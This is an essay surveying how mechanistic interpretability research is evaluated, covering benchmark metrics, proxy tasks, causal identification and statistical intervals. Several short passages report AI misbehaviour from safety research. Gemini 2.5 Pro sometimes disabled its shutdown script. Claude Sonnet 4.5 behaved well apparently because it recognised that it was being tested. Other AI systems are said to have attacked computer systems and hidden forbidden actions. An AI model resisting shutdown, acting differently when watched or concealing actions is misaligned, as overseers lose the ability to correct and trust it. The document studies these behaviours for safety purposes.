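Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a common test with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). It covers five language models and four tasks, including arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the two-name task studied in GPT-2.

In the *circuit localisation* track, a method has to rank a model's components or connections by importance. The organisers keep the top-ranked ones, knock out the rest, and calculate

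f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is performance on the task, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything knocked out. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes. If k is the share of the model that is kept, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR measures how well circuits perform, so higher is better, while CMD measures how far they depart from the full model, so lower is better. Suppose that, at one size, circuit A reaches 90% of the model's performance and circuit B reaches 130%. B contributes more to CPR (1.3 against 0.9), but A does better on CMD because its distance from the model is 0.1 and B's is 0.3. CPR is the more useful metric for finding a small part of the model that does the job, and CMD is more useful for describing the model. Earlier studies often reported one faithfulness score without choosing between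 these goals, which is partly why Miller and colleagues found scores above 100% so confusing.

The *causal variable localisation* track starts from a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as whether an addition carries a one. A method has to find where the model stores the variable, and the organisers test the answer with interchange interventions.

Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at locating causal variables, while the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it learns from interventions much like those used in the test. Makelov and colleagues had shown that a direction trained this way can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and a high score would not reveal that.

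This benchmark is the clearest case of the common task method in this area. It has shared tasks, automatic scores and public leaderboards, and BlackboxNLP used it for a shared task in 2025. It resembles earlier competitions too closely to be a coincidence, and it came largely from academics in language technology, where such competitions had been normal since the 1980s. Researchers can now make fair comparisons, which was impossible while every study chose its own ablation and sentences. The scores also come from interventions, so researchers are not going back to judging explanations by observed correlations alone.

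The drawback is that the organisers choose the question. A method can get the top score by locating a carried 1 without anyone asking whether the model adds numbers in some other way. The organisers can compare a method's answer with the truth for only one of the five models, a small network built to contain a known circuit. For the others, the score measures the effects of the chosen interventions, and a better score means a better explanation only if those effects are what an explanation should capture.

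### Judging by practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards scores for other reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had abandoned the goal of complete reverse engineering. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which give objective feedback on today's models and stand in for a goal that nobody can test yet.

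Their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, had persuaded them. They compared designs by how well each one reconstructed activations with few latents, but could not say what a better score meant. "And what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" they ask. They learned more from testing a definite prediction, that classifiers built on latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data. The prediction mostly proved false. So the pragmatic programme began by rejecting one kind of score, borrowed from machine learning, in favour of another.

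Their leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The experiment exposed a failure that the ordinary tests had missed. But the 8% was measured under the intervention, and it equals the rate for a model unaware of being tested only if the subtraction removes all of that awareness and changes nothing else that matters.

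Another example needed no access to the model's internals. While working through mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and told it that shutdown took absolute priority. It then always complied. Unlike many elaborate explanations, their guess led to an intervention that could have failed. A clearer command might also have worked on a model that was not confused, so the result supports their explanation without proving it.

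The programme adopts only part of the common task method. A proxy task provides a score, but each team may choose its own, and there is no shared dataset or neutral referee. Nanda and colleagues allow researchers on exploratory projects to choose the task after they have their results. That flexibility suits new problems, for which no benchmark exists, but it lets researchers pick a task on which their method happens to do well. The post's advice to try simple methods first, such as prompting, gives some protection against this.

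The best safeguard is a type of proxy task that Nanda and colleagues take from Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. The task has a right answer that the investigators don't know in advance, so it tests explanation more directly than most benchmarks do, although a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerged on its own.

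Nanda and colleagues warn that people can optimise a proxy until it no longer tracks the goal. For example, a lie detector that flags a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could pass a test but miss every strategic lie. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the programme, argues that the entire framework carries this risk.

Others objected to the programme's aims. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance, and described the rise of deep learning as a time when AI researchers stopped trying to understand cognition and optimised "more legible metrics" instead. This account resembles the claim that machine learning's norms displaced explanation, though the commenter conceded that it is easy to make history fit such a theory afterwards. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should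 follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. Shallow Review (2025), a guide to AI safety research, roughly estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing pragmatic work and 100 to 200 were working on reverse engineering, which had evidently not disappeared.

### Anthropic's priorities, and neurons again

Anthropic's team, where Olah had continued the Circuits work, changed direction more gradually. When DeepMind's team announced its programme, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told them he found objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. He said his own team explored freely until it understood what was going on. A year later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic had moved away from its long-term project of fully understanding networks. It now favoured work likely to help AI safety immediately or within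 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

His first reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. His second is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needs to find out why.

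Monitoring a model and investigating a single incident need different evidence. Monitoring is a prediction problem, so a held-out test suits it. Investigators of a single incident want to know what caused it, and they may have no similar incidents to average over. They can rerun the model with part of the context changed and see whether it acts differently. There is no leaderboard for this work, and Anthropic's team chooses its own questions about its company's models.

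The documents link only part of the two companies' changes to machine learning's influence, so they don't show the field reclaiming a community that had left it. DeepMind's post explicitly draws on machine learning's experience that complicated methods often lose to simple ones. Both companies attribute the demand for results within months to the speed of AI progress and the need to make AI safe. That demand resembles the pressure that DARPA's sponsors once put on speech researchers, but neither company traces it to them.

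Researchers are again interpreting single neurons, now with a different kind of evidence. In November 2026, according to testingthewaters, the company Goodfire argued that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than people had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons as tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They still chose neurons partly by looking at the passages that activated them most, as Olah and colleagues had looked at photographs, but they also compared the neurons with rival methods. The neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text but lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were roughly as good at steering a model as methods that need training.

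Circuit researchers in 2020 claimed that InceptionV1 used its curve neurons, so they didn't have to show that these neurons detected curves better than other detectors. Detection scores can't settle whether a model uses a neuron, because the model may rely on one that scores lower than a trained classifier.

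## Proposals to hold interpretability to causal and statistical standards

As of 2025, interpretability researchers had no shared standard for good evidence. Some reported benchmark scores, others close studies of a few neurons, and others success on practical tasks. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed adopting the rules that statisticians and economists apply to causal claims. The dead salmon paper makes the broadest of these proposals.

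### Sixteen voxels in a salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported scanning a dead 18-inch salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They tested whether the signal in each of 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, was stronger while the photographs were showing than during rest. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

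With 8,064 independent tests, about eight would pass that threshold by chance. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even after they relaxed the threshold to 0.25.

According to *Go Figure*, people still cite the study as evidence that brain scans are unreliable, although its only message was that researchers should correct for multiple tests. Many already did. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted 193 of 260 papers (74%) in *NeuroImage* in 2008 that made a correction, though only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had done so. Every major analysis package already included these corrections.

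*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any system that is known to lack the relevant mechanism but for which an analysis still produces an explanation, such as the random BERT with its film reviews. The comparison is loose, because correcting for multiple tests removed the salmon's result but would not remove everything a probe finds in a random network. Most of the paper's proposal therefore addresses problems that this correction would not solve.

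### Declaring the question first

*The Dead Salmons* treats every explanation as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that answers questions about a network. A researcher declares three things. The first is a distribution μ over *queries*, which are questions such as "What would the network output if this head's activation were zero?" The second is the class of explanations allowed, such as all circuits or all linear probes. The third is a measure D of the distance between the surrogate's answer and the network's. The *risk* of an explanation e is its average error:

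L(e) = E[ D(q(N), Sₑ(q)) ], with the query q drawn from μ

Here N is the network together with the inputs of interest, q(N) is the network's true answer to the query, and Sₑ(q) is the surrogate's answer. The best explanation is the one in the allowed class with the lowest risk.

This formula has the same form as the expected error that machine learning researchers estimate with a held-out test, with queries in place of examples. The proposal keeps prediction as a standard, but has researchers specify what the explanation should predict, which can include the results of interventions. Several existing scores are special cases of the formula. For probe accuracy, the queries involve no intervention and the surrogates are linear classifiers. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus the risk when every swap of activations counts equally.

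A small example shows why the choice of queries matters. A network's input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit keeps some components and sets the others to zero. The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit's output differs from the network's, and the last column gives the risk if all five queries have equal weight.

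| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |

An ordinary faithfulness score uses only the first column of numbers, where three circuits tie. Choosing the smallest of the three discards the only circuit that is right about every intervention and leaves "A only" and "B only" tied. Once the queries include interventions on A and B, only one circuit has zero risk. Adding queries can remove explanations from the set that fit perfectly, but can't add any. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will break the tie. If a tie remains, the paper proposes that researchers report all the tied explanations, not just the one their method returned.

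The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. *Estimation error* occurs when a new sample of sentences or a new random seed changes the answer. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the allowed kind has a high risk, as when a straight line is fitted to a sharply curved relationship. *Non-identifiability* occurs when explanations tie, as in the table. The fourth is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when someone measures how well a probe detects tense and concludes that the network uses tense. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models expose much of the mismatch. Neither can break a tie, so the paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems.

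Its practical advice is less demanding than its notation. Authors should state the scope of a claim, report the remaining risk, give a measure of uncertainty, and compare the result with a null model. They don't need to write out the formula, but should be able to say what its parts are if asked. Many null models require no retraining, and some need at most one run of the network. A null model that randomises every weight tests whether training matters at all, while one that randomises a single block of layers tests whether the learned weights in that block matter.

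Researchers can still choose queries that favour a preferred explanation. The paper acknowledges this and asks only that they make the choice visible. Some of these standards also predate the proposal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes *causal scrubbing*, a 2022 method in which researchers replace activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent under their hypothesis, then check whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Researchers cannot test a vague hypothesis this way, because it does not specify which inputs are equivalent.

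### What papers claim and what they support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning (association, intervention and counterfactuals) to a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim an effect under the conditions tested. A claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt is counterfactual.

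In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. That share depends on how one reads certain verbs. For example, they treated "encodes" as a word that can carry a counterfactual meaning, but acknowledged that its use may only be a convention of the field.

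They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about simple cases. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one attention head disabled and see whether the answer changes, and *The Dead Salmons* treats such an effect as identifiable because the network and the intervention are fully specified. The warning is more convincing for claims about concepts. To test whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, a researcher must first establish which activations amount to recognising it.

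Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for a statement of the assumptions that connect an experiment to its causal conclusion. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not open a pathway the network normally leaves unused. They call reporting a score, such as faithfulness, instead of stating these assumptions *validation-metric substitution*.

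| Ten papers, one coder | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| States identification assumptions in a section of their own | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Tests whether an assumption could be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Substitutes a validation metric for assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, "partly" means that the paper discusses assumptions elsewhere. The two papers that clearly separated a score from its assumptions both critiqued existing methods. One was Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading patches.

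Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so their counts don't show how common the problem is. At least one of their classifications is also questionable. They record no falsifiability test for the two-name circuit, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit was incomplete, found some, and reported them.

In a second audit, two coders independently coded 30 papers, and again neither found a section on identification assumptions. This adds little, because they had only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are hardly enough to tell whether a paper has such a section. Lin and Liu counted 19 to 26 papers with metric substitution, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

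The coders also often disagreed about how fully papers disclosed their assumptions, giving the same answer for only 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that the coders would have agreed on about 42% of papers by chance. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, since clear disclosures would be easy to code. That is possible, but an unclear coding rule would also produce disagreement.

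One person read ten influential or recent papers in full and found that none set out its assumptions under a separate heading, though more than half discussed some of them. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they want authors to number the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

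### Intervals for faithfulness

Asiaee, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, addresses the narrower problem of how researchers report interventional tests. They usually give the result as a single number, even if they checked the results as they came in and stopped when the number looked good. His method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, first defines the quantity to be estimated (the estimand) as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over declared distributions of inputs and interventions. It then puts an interval around the estimate.

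If someone fixes the number of tests n beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with half-width

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the allowed chance of missing the true average. For a 95% interval, δ is 0.05. This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are wide enough to hold at every stopping point at once. With 2,000 tests, the simplest version has a half-width of 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a test of fixed length. A more elaborate version, which takes account of how little the scores vary, brought it down to about 0.005 in his GPT-2 experiments.

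His first experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. He compressed one hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer, then tested whether the compressed and original networks still agreed when he replaced some of the units' values with values from another image. For the best compressed version, agreement was 0.990 when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped and 0.689 when the chance was 50%. Both numbers measure the fidelity of the same compression, so a reader learns very little from either one without the swap rate.

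The second experiment used the two-name task again. In sentences where the model would otherwise fail, Asiaee restored between 3 and 13 heads to their normal activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name this recovered.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests needed to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 413 |
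| 11 | 0.971 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 357 |

The narrow intervals don't show which of these sets is the mechanism. Three heads recovered almost as much as thirteen, and adding heads to the smallest set slightly lowered the average. Asiaee says that his method addresses estimation but does not resolve identification.

A more precise estimate can make a misleading score more persuasive. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same search method, and reports that the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on held-out data. In these cases, running more tests would have confirmed the wrong ranking, and for one method, choosing the circuit with the higher score lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

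Statisticians have begun to make proposals too. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, propose a measure of the "variance explained" by a circuit, modelled on R² in regression, and methods to control false discoveries when researchers screen thousands of neurons. They worry that many findings rest on a few chosen examples. The methods for controlling false discoveries are the more useful proposal, because screening that many neurons without a correction risks the same kind of false positives as the salmon scan.

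Relying on "variance explained" could repeat a mistake the field has already made, because sparse autoencoders can explain most of the variance in artificial data while missing most of the true features. Maleki and colleagues also describe a probe as a test of whether activations and a property are independent, but such a test would reject independence even for activations from a random network. Choosing a good null model therefore requires knowing what an untrained network can do, as well as statistical expertise.

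### Rewriting "this circuit is 87% faithful"

The 87% figure for the two-name circuit is a useful claim to restate precisely because Wang and colleagues documented their experiment so well. The estimand is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's, over sentences from the 15 templates. To measure the circuit's logit difference, they left all the MLPs in place and replaced every head activation outside the circuit with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names.

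The order of averaging is also part of the estimand, since the earlier two-sentence example gave 100% in one order and 137.5% in the other. Asiaee caps each sentence's score at 100%, as his intervals require. The two sentences then score 75% and 100%, which average 87.5%, and the scores no longer show that the circuit overshot on the second sentence.

Hoeffding's formula doesn't apply directly to a ratio of averages, because such a ratio has no upper limit. Resampling the sentences would give an approximate interval instead. If the 87% were an average of scores between 0 and 1, the 95% intervals would be as follows.

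| Sentences | Half-width | Interval around 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| 738 | 0.050 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.866 to 0.874 |

Generating sentences from a template takes almost no effort, so a researcher can make the interval as narrow as they like. But this interval describes only new sentences from the same 15 templates. For a claim about two-name sentences in general, the templates themselves are the sample. If the score varies mainly between templates, the half-width is closer to 0.35, the value for n = 15. Even that value is valid only if the templates are a random sample of the ways people write such sentences, and they are not.

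Other sets of 26 heads, chosen at random from the trained model and scored in the same way, make a better null model than a network with random weights. A random network can't do the task, so both logit differences would be near zero and their ratio would be meaningless. Shi and colleagues had already compared this circuit with random ones, and *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to search for circuits, includes a random circuit of the same size among its routine checks.

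With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random set does as well as the circuit, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Someone who tests ten circuits and divides the 5% threshold by ten needs a p-value of 0.005 or lower, which takes at least 199 random sets. The comparison also favors the circuit if the researcher found it by searching on the same sentences, because nobody chose the random sets for their performance on those sentences. The researcher should compare the circuit with the random sets on new sentences.

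With an invented interval and an invented result for the null, the rewritten claim might read:

> On new sentences from these 15 templates, the model retains 87% of its average preference for the right name (95% interval, 85% to 89%) when the 26 heads and all the MLPs are kept and the other heads are replaced with their three-name averages. None of 20 random sets of 26 heads preserved as much (p = 0.048).

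This longer statement is a narrower claim than "87% faithful". It means only that these heads preserve the behaviour better than random ones under one kind of replacement. It does not mean that the model has no other way to find the answer, that every head in the set is needed, or that the heads do what their names suggest. Supporting those claims requires the separate experiments on backup heads and on the position signal, which an interval around the 87% cannot replace.

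### Objections to the new rules

Some researchers would rather wait for better methods. They have some evidence on their side, since gentler ways of deleting a property from BERT changed the estimated effect a great deal. *The Dead Salmons* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes or comparing results with random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. It is also hard to know whether a new method is better without a control. The gentler deletions looked better partly because they passed a control that the original method had failed.

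A harder objection, from the pragmatic programme at Google DeepMind, is that success on a useful task is a sufficient test. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite classifiers built on autoencoder latents that failed on unfamiliar data, and attribute the failure to a lack of identification. However, they made that diagnosis after the failure, and ordinary classifiers also fail on unfamiliar data.

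Another of their examples is a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in certain concepts. A proof guarantees that it recovers the concepts that vary, but if sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, it cannot separate them. This example is more persuasive because a researcher can check the pairs for this problem before using the tool.

For a misuse filter, the pragmatists seem right, since a company can test it on fresh requests. Their objection is weaker when no test of the real goal exists, as with a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. *The Dead Salmons* adds that a useful tool must still be compared with a baseline, since a random tool may be just as useful.

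Exploratory researchers worry that formal rules would stop them from following up on odd observations. The framework explicitly exempts exploration, and Lin and Liu would apply their rules only to papers that make causal claims. Brain imaging researchers can separate exploration from testing by using a lenient threshold to find an interesting region in half the data, then testing it on the other half. Bennett and colleagues describe this as one of the few cases where a lower threshold is acceptable. A circuit researcher could likewise explore on one set of sentences and test the resulting hypothesis on another, preferably with new templates.

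Ayonrinde and Jaburi have argued that simplicity and other virtues can help researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well. These virtues can narrow the choice, but in the network with two copies of the input, swapping A and B changes nothing, so no preference that treats the two alike can choose between "A only" and "B only". That choice matters when somebody deletes A and expects the behaviour to disappear.

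People who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm have the most to gain from an identification argument, because without one they can't show that they have found that algorithm rather than another with the same score.

### How such rules have worked elsewhere

Lin and Liu use econometrics, the part of economics that estimates effects from data, as their model. Researchers in that field who claim that a treatment affects an outcome are expected to explain early in the paper why the comparison is fair. For example, they may assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would have had similar outcomes without the treatment, and that treating one person does not affect another. Readers can then dispute these assumptions instead of the statistics.

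Lin and Liu acknowledge that the norm has not ended disputes about identification, and they offer no evidence that it made economists' conclusions more reliable. The likely benefit is that critics know which assumptions to test. If Wang and colleagues had listed "patching does not open an unused pathway" among their assumptions, other researchers might have tested it sooner.

Brain imaging shows that a statistical rule can spread slowly even when everyone has the software to follow it. In 2008, *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* told researchers to describe and account for multiple tests. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* still found that 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. The 2020 review *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* found that most voxel-by-voxel analyses of language recovery after stroke lacked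 an appropriate correction. These surveys cover different kinds of study, so they don't measure a trend, but they show that guidelines and the well-known dead salmon study were not enough to make correction universal.

Researchers can also follow a rule in form only, a danger Lin and Liu recognise in their own proposal. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 225 papers that cited an article on statistical thresholds, 152 of them to justify their own threshold. Only 30 of the 152 used the default thresholds the article recommended, and none of those 30 matched both of the scan settings the recommendation depended on. Authors could treat a numbered list of assumptions the same way, copying "we assume pathway exclusivity" from one paper to the next. Requiring authors to test at least one assumption offers some protection, because a test can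 fail.

Psychology complicates the case for reform because it already had the priorities that interpretability's critics recommend. *Toward a Machine Learning Predictive-Oriented Approach to Complement Explanatory Modeling* uses Breiman's terms to describe psychology as a field where explanation dominates. Yet the field went through a replication crisis in the 2010s, when new experiments failed to reproduce many published findings. Psychologists responded with larger samples, corrections for multiple tests, and *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the data.

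In 2017 Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall proposed instead that psychologists learn from machine learning, especially its habit of testing on new data. They argued that psychology's focus on explaining behaviour had produced elaborate theories with little ability to predict it. *Putting Psychology to the Test* continued the argument in 2021. A bridge falls down if an engineer gets the calculation wrong, but a psychologist can misunderstand p-values for a whole career without any result exposing the mistake. The paper proposes using benchmarks and prediction to correct such mistakes.

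*Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters* shows how the two approaches can work together. The researchers used held-out data to find out which factors predicted wellbeing among parents whose children had left home. This exposed factors that were unlikely to matter in practice. They also compared these parents with other parents and found that health, a sense of control and social connection predicted wellbeing in general. Without the comparison, they could have mistaken these factors for ones specific to empty-nesters.

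Psychologists were adopting machine learning's main test to make their explanations more rigorous, while interpretability researchers were turning to statistics for the same purpose. The two movements overlap. Yarkoni and Westfall wanted theories to be tested on new observations, and *The Dead Salmons* proposes testing explanations on new queries, including interventions. Psychology's history shows the risk of explaining things in causal terms without testing those explanations on new data.

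### What would change

Most of the proposals would have researchers report their estimand, their ablation method, the sentences their results cover, an uncertainty interval and a null model. Méloux and colleagues would add a routine measure of how much a circuit changes when the data are resampled. Much of this takes little compute, because researchers can reuse stored activations or run a small model a few hundred more times. Reporting these details would also make results easier to compare, since faithfulness scores often differ only because teams replaced activations in different ways.

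Under these standards, a probe that beats guessing would no longer support the claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment, because probes on random networks do about as well. High scores for descriptions of autoencoder latents could not show that a model had learned the concepts described. Many researchers who say they found *the* circuit for a behaviour could say only that they found a circuit that reproduces it under certain replacements. Other conclusions, such as those about how reversing the position signal or repeating "Mary" affects GPT-2, would need little change.

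The rules would leave several problems unsolved. If the available interventions cannot distinguish between two explanations, an honest report will list both, but a person who needs to edit the model still has to choose one. An estimand may also be precise but not useful, such as a Shapley average when a loan applicant wants to know what to change. Someone still has to decide which inputs the claim should cover. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves when it does not classify its input as a test needs a sample of such situations, and a confidence interval cannot replace that sample.
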